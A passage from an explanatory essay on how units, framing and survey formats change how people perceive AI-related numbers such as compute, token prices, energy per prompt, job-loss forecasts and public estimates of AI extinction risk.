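Expressing the amounts in cents made them seem further apart and made people more willing to wait for the larger one, in both samples. Expressing the delays in days made them seem further apart in the two student samples, but had no detectable effect on this among the online workers. Only the first sample showed a clear effect of days on choices. People who were better with numbers were no less susceptible. Stevens and colleagues stopped adding participants once the evidence reached a moderate threshold in either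 direction, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

Schley, Lembregts and Peters (2017), in *The role of evaluation mode on the unit effect*, found the effect in three studies when people evaluated options together, but it was weaker when they evaluated them one after another. People judging a single product may even prefer smaller numbers. *Are All Units Created Equal?* reports that describing a good feature in its usual unit improved evaluations, even when that lowered the number. The unit effect is therefore more likely in a chart that shows GPT-4 next to Grok 4 than in an announcement about one model.

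Few people have any sense of how much a FLOP is. Shen and Urminsky (2013), in *Making Sense of Nonsense*, tested what happens when people don't know the unit at all. They invited 84 students to bid for a sum in an unnamed currency, X. The sum was either X0.69 (in British pounds) or X6.83 (in Chinese yuan), each worth one dollar. When the X was in smaller type than the number, students bid an average of $0.93 for X0.69 and $5.39 for X6.83. When the X was in larger type, the averages were $1.98 and $3.32, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

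In another experiment, the researchers gave the length of a matchstick in an invented unit, the "zq". Participants drew a 12-zq match about twice as long as a 3-zq one when the number was darker than the unit, but about the same length when the unit was darker. Shen and Urminsky conclude that people react to the number unless something makes them notice that they don't understand the unit.

This suggests that "480 trillion trillion FLOP more" will impress readers more than "4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP more". It's less clear how they react to "1.4 orders of magnitude", because the experiments converted between ordinary units, which preserves ratios, and taking a logarithm doesn't. A reader who thinks 1.4 is small may be neglecting the unit, or may not know what an order of magnitude is.

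### Miles per gallon and tokens per dollar

Inverting a ratio can change which of two improvements looks larger. The classic case is the miles-per-gallon illusion, which Richard Larrick and Jack Soll described in 2008. They asked 77 college students to rank five car replacements by how much fuel each would save someone who drives 10,000 miles a year.

| Old and new car, in miles per gallon | Gain in miles per gallon | Gallons saved over 10,000 miles |
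|---|---|---|
| 34 to 50 | 16 | 94 |
| 18 to 28 | 10 | 198 |
| 42 to 48 | 6 | 30 |
| 16 to 20 | 4 | 125 |
| 22 to 24 | 2 | 38 |

Sixty percent of the students ranked the changes by the gain in miles per gallon, and 1% ranked them by the fuel saved. The fuel a car uses is the distance driven divided by its miles per gallon, so an extra mile per gallon saves far more fuel in an inefficient car than in an efficient one.

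Larrick and Soll then gave 171 adults a choice between two ways to upgrade a town's cars. Replacing 100 cars that got 15 miles per gallon with ones that got 19 would save 14,035 gallons a year. Replacing 100 that got 34 with ones that got 44 would save 6,684. Of the people who saw only miles per gallon, 25% chose the plan that saved more fuel, compared with 64% of those who also saw gallons per 100 miles. This shows that adding the second measure helps, but not what would happen if it replaced miles per gallon.

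AI prices can likewise be stated in dollars per token or tokens per dollar. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of output at the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. A dollar therefore bought about 14.3 million tokens, up from 50,000. If the price halved again, to $0.035, a dollar would buy another 14.3 million tokens, which is slightly more than the entire 286-fold price fall had added. But the halving would save only 3.5 cents per million tokens, compared with $19.93 for the earlier fall.

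The better measure depends on what the buyer holds fixed. A company that needs a billion tokens a month should look at dollars per token, since its monthly bill has already fallen by $19,930 and would fall by another $35 in the new halving. A researcher with a fixed grant who can use any number of tokens should look at tokens per dollar. Larrick and Soll similarly accept that miles per gallon is useful for estimating how far a car can go on a full tank.

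Averaging efficiency figures can also mislead. *Consumers' Overestimation of Average Fuel-Efficiency* (Gamliel and Peer, 2015) reports that people estimate a car's overall efficiency by taking the simple mean of its city and highway figures, which is too high. A company that splits its tokens equally between a model that gives 1 million tokens per dollar and one that gives 9 million could make the same mistake. The simple mean is 5 million, but 1 million tokens from each model would cost $1.11 in total, so the company gets 1.8 million tokens per dollar.

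The unit can also affect how uncertain people are. UCLA Anderson Review's *Change a Unit of Measurement and Watch People Magnify Uncertainties* describes an experiment in which 294 people estimated the spread of US gasoline prices, either in dollars per gallon or in gallons per $40. Both groups gave roughly symmetrical ranges, although a range that is symmetrical in one unit can't be symmetrical in the other. *When Metrics Matter* (Zimmerman, Spiller and colleagues, 2021) converted all the answers to dollars per gallon and found that the ranges from people who had used gallons per $40 were wider on average. Similarly, if an AI price forecast is 10 million tokens per dollar, give or take 5 million, the price is 10 cents per million tokens and could rise by 10 cents or fall by about 3.3 cents.

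Another 587 people forecast sales of seltzer in single cans, packs of 8 or packs of 24. UCLA Anderson Review reports that, after conversion to cans, the ranges were wider for larger packs because people did not narrow their numbers enough to allow for the larger unit. For the same reason, survey respondents could give wider ranges for future training compute in units of 10²⁶ FLOP than in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

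US fuel labels now show fuel consumption and estimated annual fuel cost as well as miles per gallon, according to State of the Planet. But the designer must still choose the distance over which to show fuel use or cost. Columbia Business School describes an experiment in which 908 US adults chose between a cheaper car and a more efficient one after seeing fuel use or cost over 100, 15,000 or 100,000 miles. Showing the cost over 100,000 miles made people more likely to choose the efficient car. This was the intended effect, and 100,000 miles is a sensible distance because it is close to a car's lifetime, but the longer distance also makes the number bigger. Token prices also require a choice of unit. OpenAI used to list prices per 1,000 tokens, and the fall from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens would appear in that unit as a fall from 2 cents to 0.007 cents.

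### Price per token and price per task

The 286-fold fall is in the price of tokens from a model that reaches GPT-3.5's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The price fell about 19-fold a year over 23 months. The total fall is only 29-fold if measured from March 2023, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-3.5 at $2 per million tokens, a tenth of the earlier price.

A customer usually wants a finished task, and the number of tokens in a task isn't fixed. If attempts are independent, and the customer can recognise a failure at no cost and try again, then

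cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate.

Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 2,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. A newer one costs $2 per million, but it reasons at length, using 20,000 tokens per attempt, and succeeds 80% of the time. The price per token has fallen by 80%, but the cost per completed task has risen from 4 cents to 5. If a person also has to spend a dollar's worth of time checking each attempt, the cost per completed task instead falls from $2.04 to $1.30, because the newer model needs fewer attempts. A reader who has only the token prices can't work out either cost per task. The number of tokens can also change without a new model, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI changed the harness for ARC-AGI-3.

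*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated how quickly the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls. The cost of running the benchmark, which depends partly on how many tokens a model needs, fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The price of GPT-3.5-level tokens fell much faster, by a factor of 19 a year. The two rates also cover different tests and periods, so the difference between them isn't purely the effect of counting tokens.

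The estimate holds performance constant, so it measures how much less last year's results would cost today. Many customers instead move to the newest model and attempt harder tasks, so their cost per task can rise even as the price of any given result falls. Two people with accurate data can therefore disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper if one tracks the best model's cost per task and the other tracks the cost of a fixed score.

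### Energy per prompt and energy in total

In August 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and compared this with watching television for less than nine seconds. The comparison implies a television that draws about 100 watts. A few months earlier, the International Energy Agency (IEA) had estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity consumption.

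Google's figure is useful to someone worried about the energy used by asking a chatbot a question, and the IEA's is useful to people who plan power stations and grids. Neither figure can be calculated from the other, because Google did not publish the number of prompts and the IEA's figure covers everything that data centres do, including video streaming and file storage. If people sent a billion prompts a day, at 0.24 watt-hours each, the prompts would use about 0.09 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.02% of the IEA's total.

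Even if we knew the number of prompts, we couldn't calculate total energy use from the median. Suppose that 90 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and 10 long ones use 24 each. The median is still 0.24, but the mean, which determines the total, is about 2.6. Google's figure also leaves out images, video and the training of the models. The median text prompt of 2025 may also be a poor guide to the energy used by an AI agent that works for hours after one instruction.

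Critics objected mainly to what Google had left out. Shaolei Ren, who studies the environmental effects of computing at the University of California, Riverside, and the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao pointed out that Google's figure for water, about five drops per prompt, ignored the water that power stations use to generate electricity. They also criticised the carbon figure because it credited Google for buying clean energy instead of reflecting only the local grid. Changing the unit would not answer these objections, because they concern what the measurement includes.

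Google's electricity figure of 0.24 watt-hours covers more than some earlier estimates did. It includes idle machines, ordinary processors and data-centre overhead such as cooling. Counting only the AI chips in active use would have given 0.10 watt-hours.

Comparing a prompt with television helps because few people know how much a watt-hour is. Herberz, Hahnel and Brosch (2019) found in three experiments that people were more sensitive to differences in cars' energy use when they saw them in litres, a familiar unit, than in kilowatt-hours or gallons. But a familiar comparison for one prompt doesn't show whether the total is large. Google also reported that the energy used by a median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. If the number of prompts grew more than 33-fold and the mix of prompts stayed the same, Google's total would have risen even though each prompt used less energy. The IEA expected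 the total for all data centres to more than double by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours.

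## Job-loss forecasts and success rates: experiments on attitudes to AI

The experiments on units were about cars, delivery times and invented currencies, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. The evidence on job-loss forecasts is more direct, because psychologists have tested how people react to figures about AI itself. *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments, with a total of 1,907 online participants in China, that tested whether adding a breakdown by industry changes how threatening a forecast seems.

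The participants read an invented forecast that AI would replace 58% of human jobs by 2033. Wu and colleagues chose that figure partly because it falls between two published estimates, 51% for the United States and 77% for China.

### The same total with and without a breakdown

The first experiment had 322 participants and three versions of the forecast. One only repeated the 58%. Another listed the industries where jobs would be lost: logistics, manufacturing, education and arts, office administration, sales, financial management and others. The third gave the same list with a share for each industry, from about 7% to about 10%, adding up to 58%.

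Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause unemployment, from 0 to 100, and responded to ten items about the threat from AI on a seven-point scale. One item was the statement that AI poses a direct threat to human safety and well-being in the long run. The ten items therefore measure unease about AI in general more than fear of losing a job.

People who saw the shares rated unemployment from AI as less likely, and AI as less threatening, than people who saw only the total or only the list of industries. Those other two groups did not differ detectably from each other, so it was evidently the numbers that lowered the ratings, not the names of the industries.

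The other six experiments compared only the list and the shares. The table gives the average threat ratings. Its last column shows each difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary.

| Experiment | Participants | Threat, list only | Threat, list with shares | Difference | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | 4.86 | 4.27 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
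| 3 | 266 | 4.71 | 4.24 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 268 | 4.65 | 4.19 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 264 | 4.60 | 4.21 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 261 | 4.59 | 3.95 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 260 | 4.39 | 3.93 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The effect is consistent but modest. If answers follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.4 standard deviations means that a random person from the list group would report more threat than a random person from the shares group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

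### Adding and averaging

Wu and colleagues took their design from *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022). Karmarkar and Kupor told 376 American participants that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Participants rated the likelihood on an unmarked slider from 0 to 100. On average, those who saw only the total answered 56, those who also saw a list of seven kinds of flea answered 61, and those who saw the probability for each kind answered 48.

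The proposed explanation is that people add up the evidence when they see a list of causes, but do something closer to averaging when each cause has its own small number. The seven shares in the job forecast add up to 58%, but their average is 8.3%.

In their third experiment, Wu and colleagues tested whether the effect depended on such small numbers. They divided the jobs into two groups, with 28% from services and 30% from everything else, and the shares still made AI seem less threatening. In the fourth experiment, they also raised the total for the shares group to 59%, while the list group still read 58%. The shares group still gave a lower average likelihood (56.8 against 62.0) and felt less threatened. But nobody saw both totals, and few people would react to a difference of one percentage point, so the fourth experiment adds little to the third.

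Karmarkar and Kupor made a similar comparison with a medicine that causes headaches. Some participants read that it caused them in 70% of people through one protein. Others read that it caused them in 70% through one protein and in another 0.001% through a second. Adding the second cause lowered the average rating from 7.5 to 6.9 out of 10, although it could only make headaches more common.

However, most people can't be averaging literally. If everyone in the job experiments had averaged, the likelihood ratings would have been around 8 with seven shares and 29 with two, not 56 or 57. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the American data and found that most participants who saw separate probabilities gave answers close to the stated total. A small group gave very low answers, which pulled down the average.

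Ingendahl and colleagues then repeated the flea experiment and asked people to explain their answers. Some had averaged the probabilities. The effect disappeared among participants whose explanations mentioned the 58% total. In further experiments, adding a pie chart reduced the effect from 0.70 to 0.23 standard deviations, and solving a similar addition problem first removed it. In other scenarios these aids only weakened the effect, so poor arithmetic may not be the whole explanation.

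A confused minority could also explain the ratings of AI unemployment. In the fourth experiment, if one in six people in the shares group had answered about 30 and the rest had answered like the list group, the averages would differ by the amount Wu and colleagues found. Such a minority would also make answers in the shares group vary more, which they did (a standard deviation of 15 against 12). But averages and standard deviations can't show whether this minority existed.

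Lower likelihood ratings don't fully explain the lower threat ratings either. Wu and colleagues estimate that likelihood ratings account for between a sixth and a little under half of the difference in threat ratings in experiments 2 to 5. The likelihood question is also hard to interpret, because 58% is the share of jobs that AI would replace, not the probability that the forecast comes true. Someone could be 90% sure that AI will replace 58% of jobs. The average answers were close to 58, which suggests that many people repeated the forecast. Wu and colleagues also suspect that the figure served as an anchor.

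### Why the breakdown is not a restatement

A reader can't calculate the industry shares from the list, so the two groups had different information. The lower threat ratings therefore don't meet the strict definition of a framing effect. Wu and colleagues didn't test a pure restatement of the forecast, such as "AI will leave 42% of jobs to people".

Both groups read the total, so the extra information gives no reason to expect fewer job losses overall. But it could reasonably change how threatened a particular person feels. A factory worker who reads only that the losses will include manufacturing may fear that most will be there, whereas the shares show that the losses are spread almost evenly across the industries named.

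The wording of the shares is also a problem. In the preprint's English version, a machine translation, the forecast reads "about 8% of jobs replaced by AI will come from logistics". Taken literally, this means 8% of the lost jobs, or 4.6% of all jobs, and the shares should add up to 100%, but they add up to 58%. The two-part version is even odder, because every lost job must be either in services or outside them, yet the two shares cover only 58% of the losses.

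The Chinese wording may have been clearer. If it wasn't, some participants may have noticed that the numbers made no sense and trusted the forecast less, which would lower the ratings without any averaging. Karmarkar and Kupor found no difference in credibility between the two versions of their headache example, but the numbers in that example were consistent.

The forecast also covers only the jobs that AI replaces. Predicting total employment would require an estimate of new jobs as well, and economists disagree about whether those will make up for the losses. "AI will replace 58% of jobs" is therefore a different forecast from "employment will fall by 58%", although a reader could easily confuse the two.

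### Tolerance of ambiguity, policy support and job advice

In their fifth experiment, Wu and colleagues measured how comfortable people were with uncertain and complex situations, using a 13-item questionnaire. Among people with a high tolerance of ambiguity, the shares lowered the threat rating by 0.66 points. Among people with a low tolerance, they lowered it by 0.12, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. (The preprint's conclusion has this the wrong way round.)

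Wu and colleagues suggest that tolerant people pay closer attention to the details, while less tolerant people react with alarm to any version. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single experiment, and the p-value for the difference between the two groups (0.029) was not far below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

The sixth experiment asked about support for AI research, including government funding for it. Average support was 5.25 in the shares group and 4.68 in the list group. The shares group's support for AI research in particular industries was also about 0.4 points higher, whether the question described those industries as mentioned in the forecast or as not mentioned. The shares group's lower sense of threat accounted for only about a quarter of the difference in general policy support.

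In the seventh experiment, participants imagined advising a friend or relative about jobs. They rated five occupations with high exposure to AI, such as administrative clerk and insurance seller, and five with low exposure, such as interior designer and fitness trainer.

| Average recommendation, 1 to 7 | List only | List with shares |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations with high exposure to AI | 3.17 | 3.70 |
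| Occupations with low exposure to AI | 5.08 | 4.85 |
| Difference | 1.91 | 1.15 |

Both groups preferred the less exposed occupations, but the shares reduced that preference by 40%. The lower sense of threat did not explain this change. People may have worried less about exposed jobs without feeling much different about AI in general, but Wu and colleagues did not test that.

### Success rates and error rates

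An AI system's success rate and error rate, by contrast, give the same information. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and Song (2022), who told people about an AI that completed eight tasks out of ten. Some participants read that it had an "80% success rate" and others that it had a "20% error rate". Those who read the success rate trusted the AI more.

This matches the ground-beef result, and information leakage could again make the reaction reasonable. But that explanation doesn't apply to a customer reading a developer's advertisement, because a developer has a reason to mention successes however good the system is.

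### Increases and decreases

Kim and Song's experiment concerned a system's performance at one point in time, but reports of AI progress usually describe a change, and the direction of that change may matter. Walsh (2026) reports in *What Goes Up* that Courtney Lee, Christopher Bechler and Zakary Tormala found that people judge scientific findings to be larger and more important when the wording describes an increase instead of a decrease. People also considered such findings more deserving of funding and publication.

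The researchers used real and invented findings from several sciences. In one invented example, people were either more or less likely to donate to charity after playing the word game Wordle. In another study, participants read that a non-profit had identified interview behaviours that either raise or lower the chances of getting hired. They could give the non-profit part of a $20 bonus they might receive, and those who read about behaviours that raise the chances gave more.

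The two statements in each of these examples mean different things. Playing Wordle can't make people both more and less likely to donate, and knowing how to impress an interviewer is arguably more useful than knowing what puts an interviewer off. Savings and spending make a better pair, because someone with a fixed income who saves more must spend less. Results from pairs like this are the best guide to how people judge accuracy and error figures.

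Lee, Bechler and Tormala think increases seem larger because they are easier to picture. If someone adds two paper cups to a stack of three, the two new cups are visible, but the two missing from a stack that used to have five are harder to picture. Participants found the increase wording clearer, and this difference in clarity accounted for the difference in perceived size.

The team also examined nearly 74,000 articles from ten behavioural and general science journals. A sizeable majority described their findings as increases, and other researchers cited those articles more often. The wording may not have caused the extra citations, because researchers may describe their strongest results as increases. Readers would then be right to take the wording as a sign of importance.

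### "Accuracy rose" and "errors fell"

Both lines of research suggest that "accuracy rose" will make a better impression than "errors fell", even when both describe the same test results. "Accuracy" draws attention to what the system gets right, and "rose" describes an increase. The prediction is weaker when the sentences include numbers, because most of the increase-and-decrease experiments described findings without them. Tormala accepts that numbers might make people less susceptible, although he adds that earlier research gives reason to doubt that.

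When a model's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, wording and number size favour different descriptions of the improvement. "Accuracy rose by 5 percentage points" has the favourable wording, but "errors fell by 50%" has the larger number, which the unit effect suggests will impress people who compare the two claims. No experiment seems to have tested whether the wording or the number has the stronger influence.

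The influences should reinforce each other when a model gets worse. If accuracy drops from 95% to 90%, "errors doubled" describes an increase, draws attention to failures and presents the change as larger. "Accuracy fell by 5 percentage points" does none of these. Wording may therefore matter more in reports of deterioration than of improvement.

Leaving the numbers out creates a different problem, because readers may assume that a finding matters more than it does. *News reports that don't report magnitude of scientific findings* (2024) describes a University of Michigan study, led by Audrey Michal, on news coverage that omits the size of an effect. For example, "accuracy rose" could mean a gain of 20 percentage points or of 0.2.

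### Lasting effects and informed readers

Wu and colleagues' participants answered immediately after reading a single forecast, so the results don't show whether a breakdown by industry still affects people a week later. People who follow the news also see competing forecasts, and a second article with a different total might affect them more than the layout of the first. The job advice was also hypothetical.

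The evidence on informed readers is also thin. In their second experiment, Wu and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with algorithms, and adjusting for the answers barely changed how much of the effect perceived likelihood explained. This doesn't show how people who know a lot about algorithms would react. Lee, Bechler and Tormala found that people with PhDs also judged increases to be larger, so education alone doesn't seem to prevent the effect. But someone with a PhD may not be an expert in the subject they are judging. An AI researcher who already knows a model's earlier scores can check "accuracy rose" against them, and a labour economist who reads that AI will replace 58% of jobs will probably ask how the forecaster counted them.

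## Public estimates of extinction risk: 5% or 1 in 15 million

People in the job-loss experiments reacted to a number that researchers gave them, but in surveys about human extinction they give their own estimates, which can change greatly depending on how researchers ask for them. The median answer to the same question was 5% in one survey and 1 in 15 million in a follow-up.

### The survey beside the tournament

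The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in fields such as AI and nuclear war and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. To gauge public opinion, FRI also asked 912 college graduates similar questions. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fell between those of the superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and those of the specialists (6% and 3%).

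FRI then asked people from the same sample again, using a different format. It first showed them ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning during one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Then it asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X chance" of each catastrophe.

| Median answer | In percentages | The same as 1 in X | In the follow-up | Ratio |
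|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The first median fell by just under 5 percentage points, which would be an unremarkable change in an opinion poll, but this was a fall by a factor of about 750,000. The ratio matters more to anyone who weighs risks by expected harm. With a world population of 8 billion, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530.

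The lightning example also shows how far apart the answers are. An extinction risk of 5% is 15,000 times a given person's risk of death by lightning, while a risk of 1 in 15 million is one-fiftieth of the lightning risk.

The median for AI barely changed as a share of the median for all causes, from 40% in the first survey to 50% in the second. People's sense of how AI compares with other dangers may therefore be more stable than their numerical estimates of the risk, although a ratio of two medians doesn't show how any individual answered.

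The medians also don't show how many people changed their minds. If 51 people out of 100 answer 5% and the other 49 answer 1 in 15 million, the median is 5%. If two of the 51 then switch to the lower answer, the median drops to 1 in 15 million. The real change was probably much broader. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director said that the public had changed their beliefs a lot.

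### The format or the examples

The two surveys differed in at least two ways, because FRI both changed the answer format and added the examples. To separate the effects, researchers would need to test all four combinations of answer format and examples.

| | No examples of tiny probabilities | Examples of tiny probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in percentages | First survey: 5% | Missing |
| Answer as 1 in X | Missing | Follow-up: 1 in 15 million |

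Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about which change mattered more. One saw strong evidence of anchoring, people's tendency to give answers close to a number they have just seen or have in mind. This commenter thought anchoring worked in both directions, because a request for a percentage makes people think of numbers from 1 to 99. Another expected the many low-probability examples to matter more than the format and offered a small bet on it.

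The first commenter replied that the effect would persist even with few examples. In everyday life, people see odds used for rare events such as winning the lottery, and percentages for uncertain ones such as elections. The commenter also felt that "0.1%" sounds like a low estimate of extinction risk and "1 in a thousand" like a high one. Some people may just want to say that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely, and pick whatever number conveys this in the format they are given.

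The second commenter proposed an experiment that would fill part of the table. One group would see the very unlikely examples as percentages, with the risk from lightning written as 0.0003%. Another would see the 1-in-X format with much more likely events, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the examples matter most, the first group should give lower estimates.

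FRI did run a related test, which suggests that the examples affected people's answers. It removed the lowest-probability examples from the list and asked members of the public again. According to Karger, the research director, several of them chose the lowest probability on whichever list they saw. These people were using the list as a ranking, with extinction at the bottom, so their answers would change with the list. Karger said they could be badly miscalibrated, or they could just be trying to say that the risk is very low.

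Removing examples while keeping the format can't show how much of the original drop came from the format. A third possible cause is that everyone in the follow-up was answering for the second time. Some may have thought the question over since the first survey, or taken the new request as a hint that their earlier answers were wrong.

Respondents could reasonably treat the examples as a hint too. A researcher who lists the odds of death by lightning seems to suggest that the answer is of a similar size, and Sher and McKenzie defend this kind of inference from a speaker's choices. But FRI chose the examples to help people think about small probabilities, not because it knew that the risk of extinction was small, so the list is not evidence of how likely extinction is.

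The examples are also an odd comparison class for extinction. Lightning and the presidency involve one person among millions, so people can picture a 1 in 300,000 chance as one death in a city of 300,000. Human extinction would happen to everyone or to nobody, so people can't picture a 1 in 15 million chance of it in the same way, and they may find the format harder to use.

### Would specialists' answers change as well?

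FRI has not reported repeating the test with superforecasters or specialists. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that the effect had probably influenced the tournament less. The employee reasoned that most of the specialists already had well-considered views and that superforecasters should be better at converting between odds and percentages.

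The first commenter agreed that the new format would probably affect superforecasters and specialists less than the public, but pointed out that the effect on them could still be large. If it lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and specialists' by a factor of 10,000, both drops would be smaller than the public's. But the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 263,000, and the specialists' from 3% to about 1 in 333,000. The eightfold difference between the two groups would nearly disappear.

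This possibility is worth taking seriously. FRI's briefing on AI risk gave the tournament's participants seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, so they too had numbers to anchor on. Superforecasters also earned their reputation on a different kind of question. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that the programme behind that reputation was designed to help intelligence analysts and needed questions whose answers would soon be known. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can forecast rare or unprecedented events.

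Superforecasters, however, gave tiny numbers even when answering in percentages, and their individual estimates of extinction from AI differed by many orders of magnitude. People who are willing to write several zeros after a decimal point have less need of another format to express small probabilities.

Track records don't show which answers to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute later scored the participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk.

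### Testing people on known probabilities

Researchers can't check a forecast of extinction, but they can use rare events with known frequencies to test which way of asking works best. Karger gave the example of asking people for the probability that lightning or a falling fridge will kill someone, with different groups answering in different ways. When Karger gave the interview in 2024, FRI was running a large experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov. Some methods were producing more accurate answers than others, but only a few hundred people had taken part, and Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up.

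Morris, in a post written with FRI about its research plans, calls the difficulty a "Heisenberg effect" because measuring a belief changes it. People usually treat a very small probability as zero, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. One remedy FRI planned to test starts with comparisons rather than a number. The researcher names a known risk, such as being struck by lightning, and asks only whether the risk in question is higher or lower. Repeating this with other known risks narrows the range.

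FRI also planned to test whether forecasters contradict themselves when they compare very small probabilities, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth. The results would matter for policy, because some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't distinguish 0.000001% from 0.001%, governments should treat the first as if it were the second, a thousand times higher. A reader of the post objected that forecasters probably mistake 0.000001% for 0.001% more often than the reverse, because few people ever think about events that rare.

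A method of eliciting probabilities that works for lightning deaths might fail for extinction. People can use news reports and statistics to judge how often lightning kills, but to judge the risk of extinction they have to weigh arguments about something that has never happened. Better elicitation could stop people from writing 2% when they mean "almost never", but it can't show whether that belief is correct.

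### Text boxes, sliders and buttons

Even without examples, how people enter their answers can affect the result. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls in which a total of about 570 Americans estimated how likely very advanced AI is to cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". Some typed a number, some moved a slider, and others pressed a button marked with a range.

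People who saw the buttons gave substantially lower answers. One of the two researchers suggested that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers more noticeable and more socially acceptable. If so, the buttons had a smaller version of the effect that the ten examples may have had in FRI's follow-up. AI Impacts warns that this was a "small and scrappy" poll without careful analysis or error checking, so it is a better source of hypotheses than of estimates.

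The same people answered again after reading an argument about AI risk, and 65% didn't change their answers. Those who used sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. A researcher who counted every change as persuasion would therefore find more of it with sliders than with text boxes.

The argument that experts put substantial probability on extinction, "e.g. 5%", was the least effective at raising people's estimates. A reader suggested that the number had served as an anchor. The median answer across the poll was 11%, so the figure meant to alarm people was lower than many of their own estimates. The anchoring explanation is a guess, but it shows how the same 5% could frighten someone who had been thinking of 1 in 15 million and reassure someone who had been thinking of 20%.

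The mean in this poll was 24%, more than twice the median. Means of probabilities depend heavily on the highest answers. If nine people say 1 in 30 million and one says 50%, the mean is 5%, which none of them believes. The most common answer can differ from both the mean and the median. In an earlier US survey, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, while the most common response was about 1%. A journalist could report either figure as the typical American's view, and readers couldn't calculate one from the other.

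The format may partly explain why 1% was a popular answer. It is the smallest whole percentage above zero, so it's a natural choice for anyone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but not impossible. In the other format, some of these people might have answered 1 in 100 and others 1 in 10 million. As an example of how loosely people use percentages at this end of the scale, Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the risk of extinction at about 15%.

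In 2024 Rethink Priorities also asked 1,452 British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving probabilities. After weighting the answers to represent the population, it estimated that 9% would name AI. When the polling company YouGov let people choose up to three causes from a list in 2023, 17% chose AI. Climate change showed the opposite pattern, with 58% naming it unprompted and 38% choosing it from the list.

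The figure for climate change may be lower because YouGov's respondents chose about two causes on average, while nearly everyone in the later survey named three. That difference makes the rise for AI more telling. Rethink Priorities suggests the rise may have occurred because people don't think of AI until they see it on a list, or because they think of it but worry about looking silly.

### Seven bins at Harvard

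Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares gave the talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. The audience chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely without outside interference.

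The lowest option was "under 5%", and Kestin and Soares counted everyone who chose it as 2.5%. Someone who believed 4% and someone who believed 1 in 30 million would have given the same answer, so this format couldn't detect a disagreement as large as the one between FRI's two surveys. AI Impacts offered at least two options for answers under 5%.

Wide bins can also make a change look larger or smaller than it was. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from the 40–60% bin to the 60–80% bin, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoint of each bin. But the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people stayed in the same bin. A binned median can only move by whole bins. For an individual, a move from 59% to 61% would count as a 20-point change, while a move from 41% to 59% would count as no change.

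The result also depends on how a range is converted to a single number. AI Impacts used something like the geometric mean, which for 5–25% is about 11%. The midpoint, the kind of value Kestin and Soares used, would be 15%. No such rule can recover the number the person would have typed into an empty box.

The high estimates at Harvard should not be attributed to the bins alone, however. Kestin and Soares give several reasons why their figures exceed the 5% median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, including the binned answers, the assumption of unimpeded development, and the fact that people who choose to attend such a talk are probably not typical.

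### Reading a stated 1 in X

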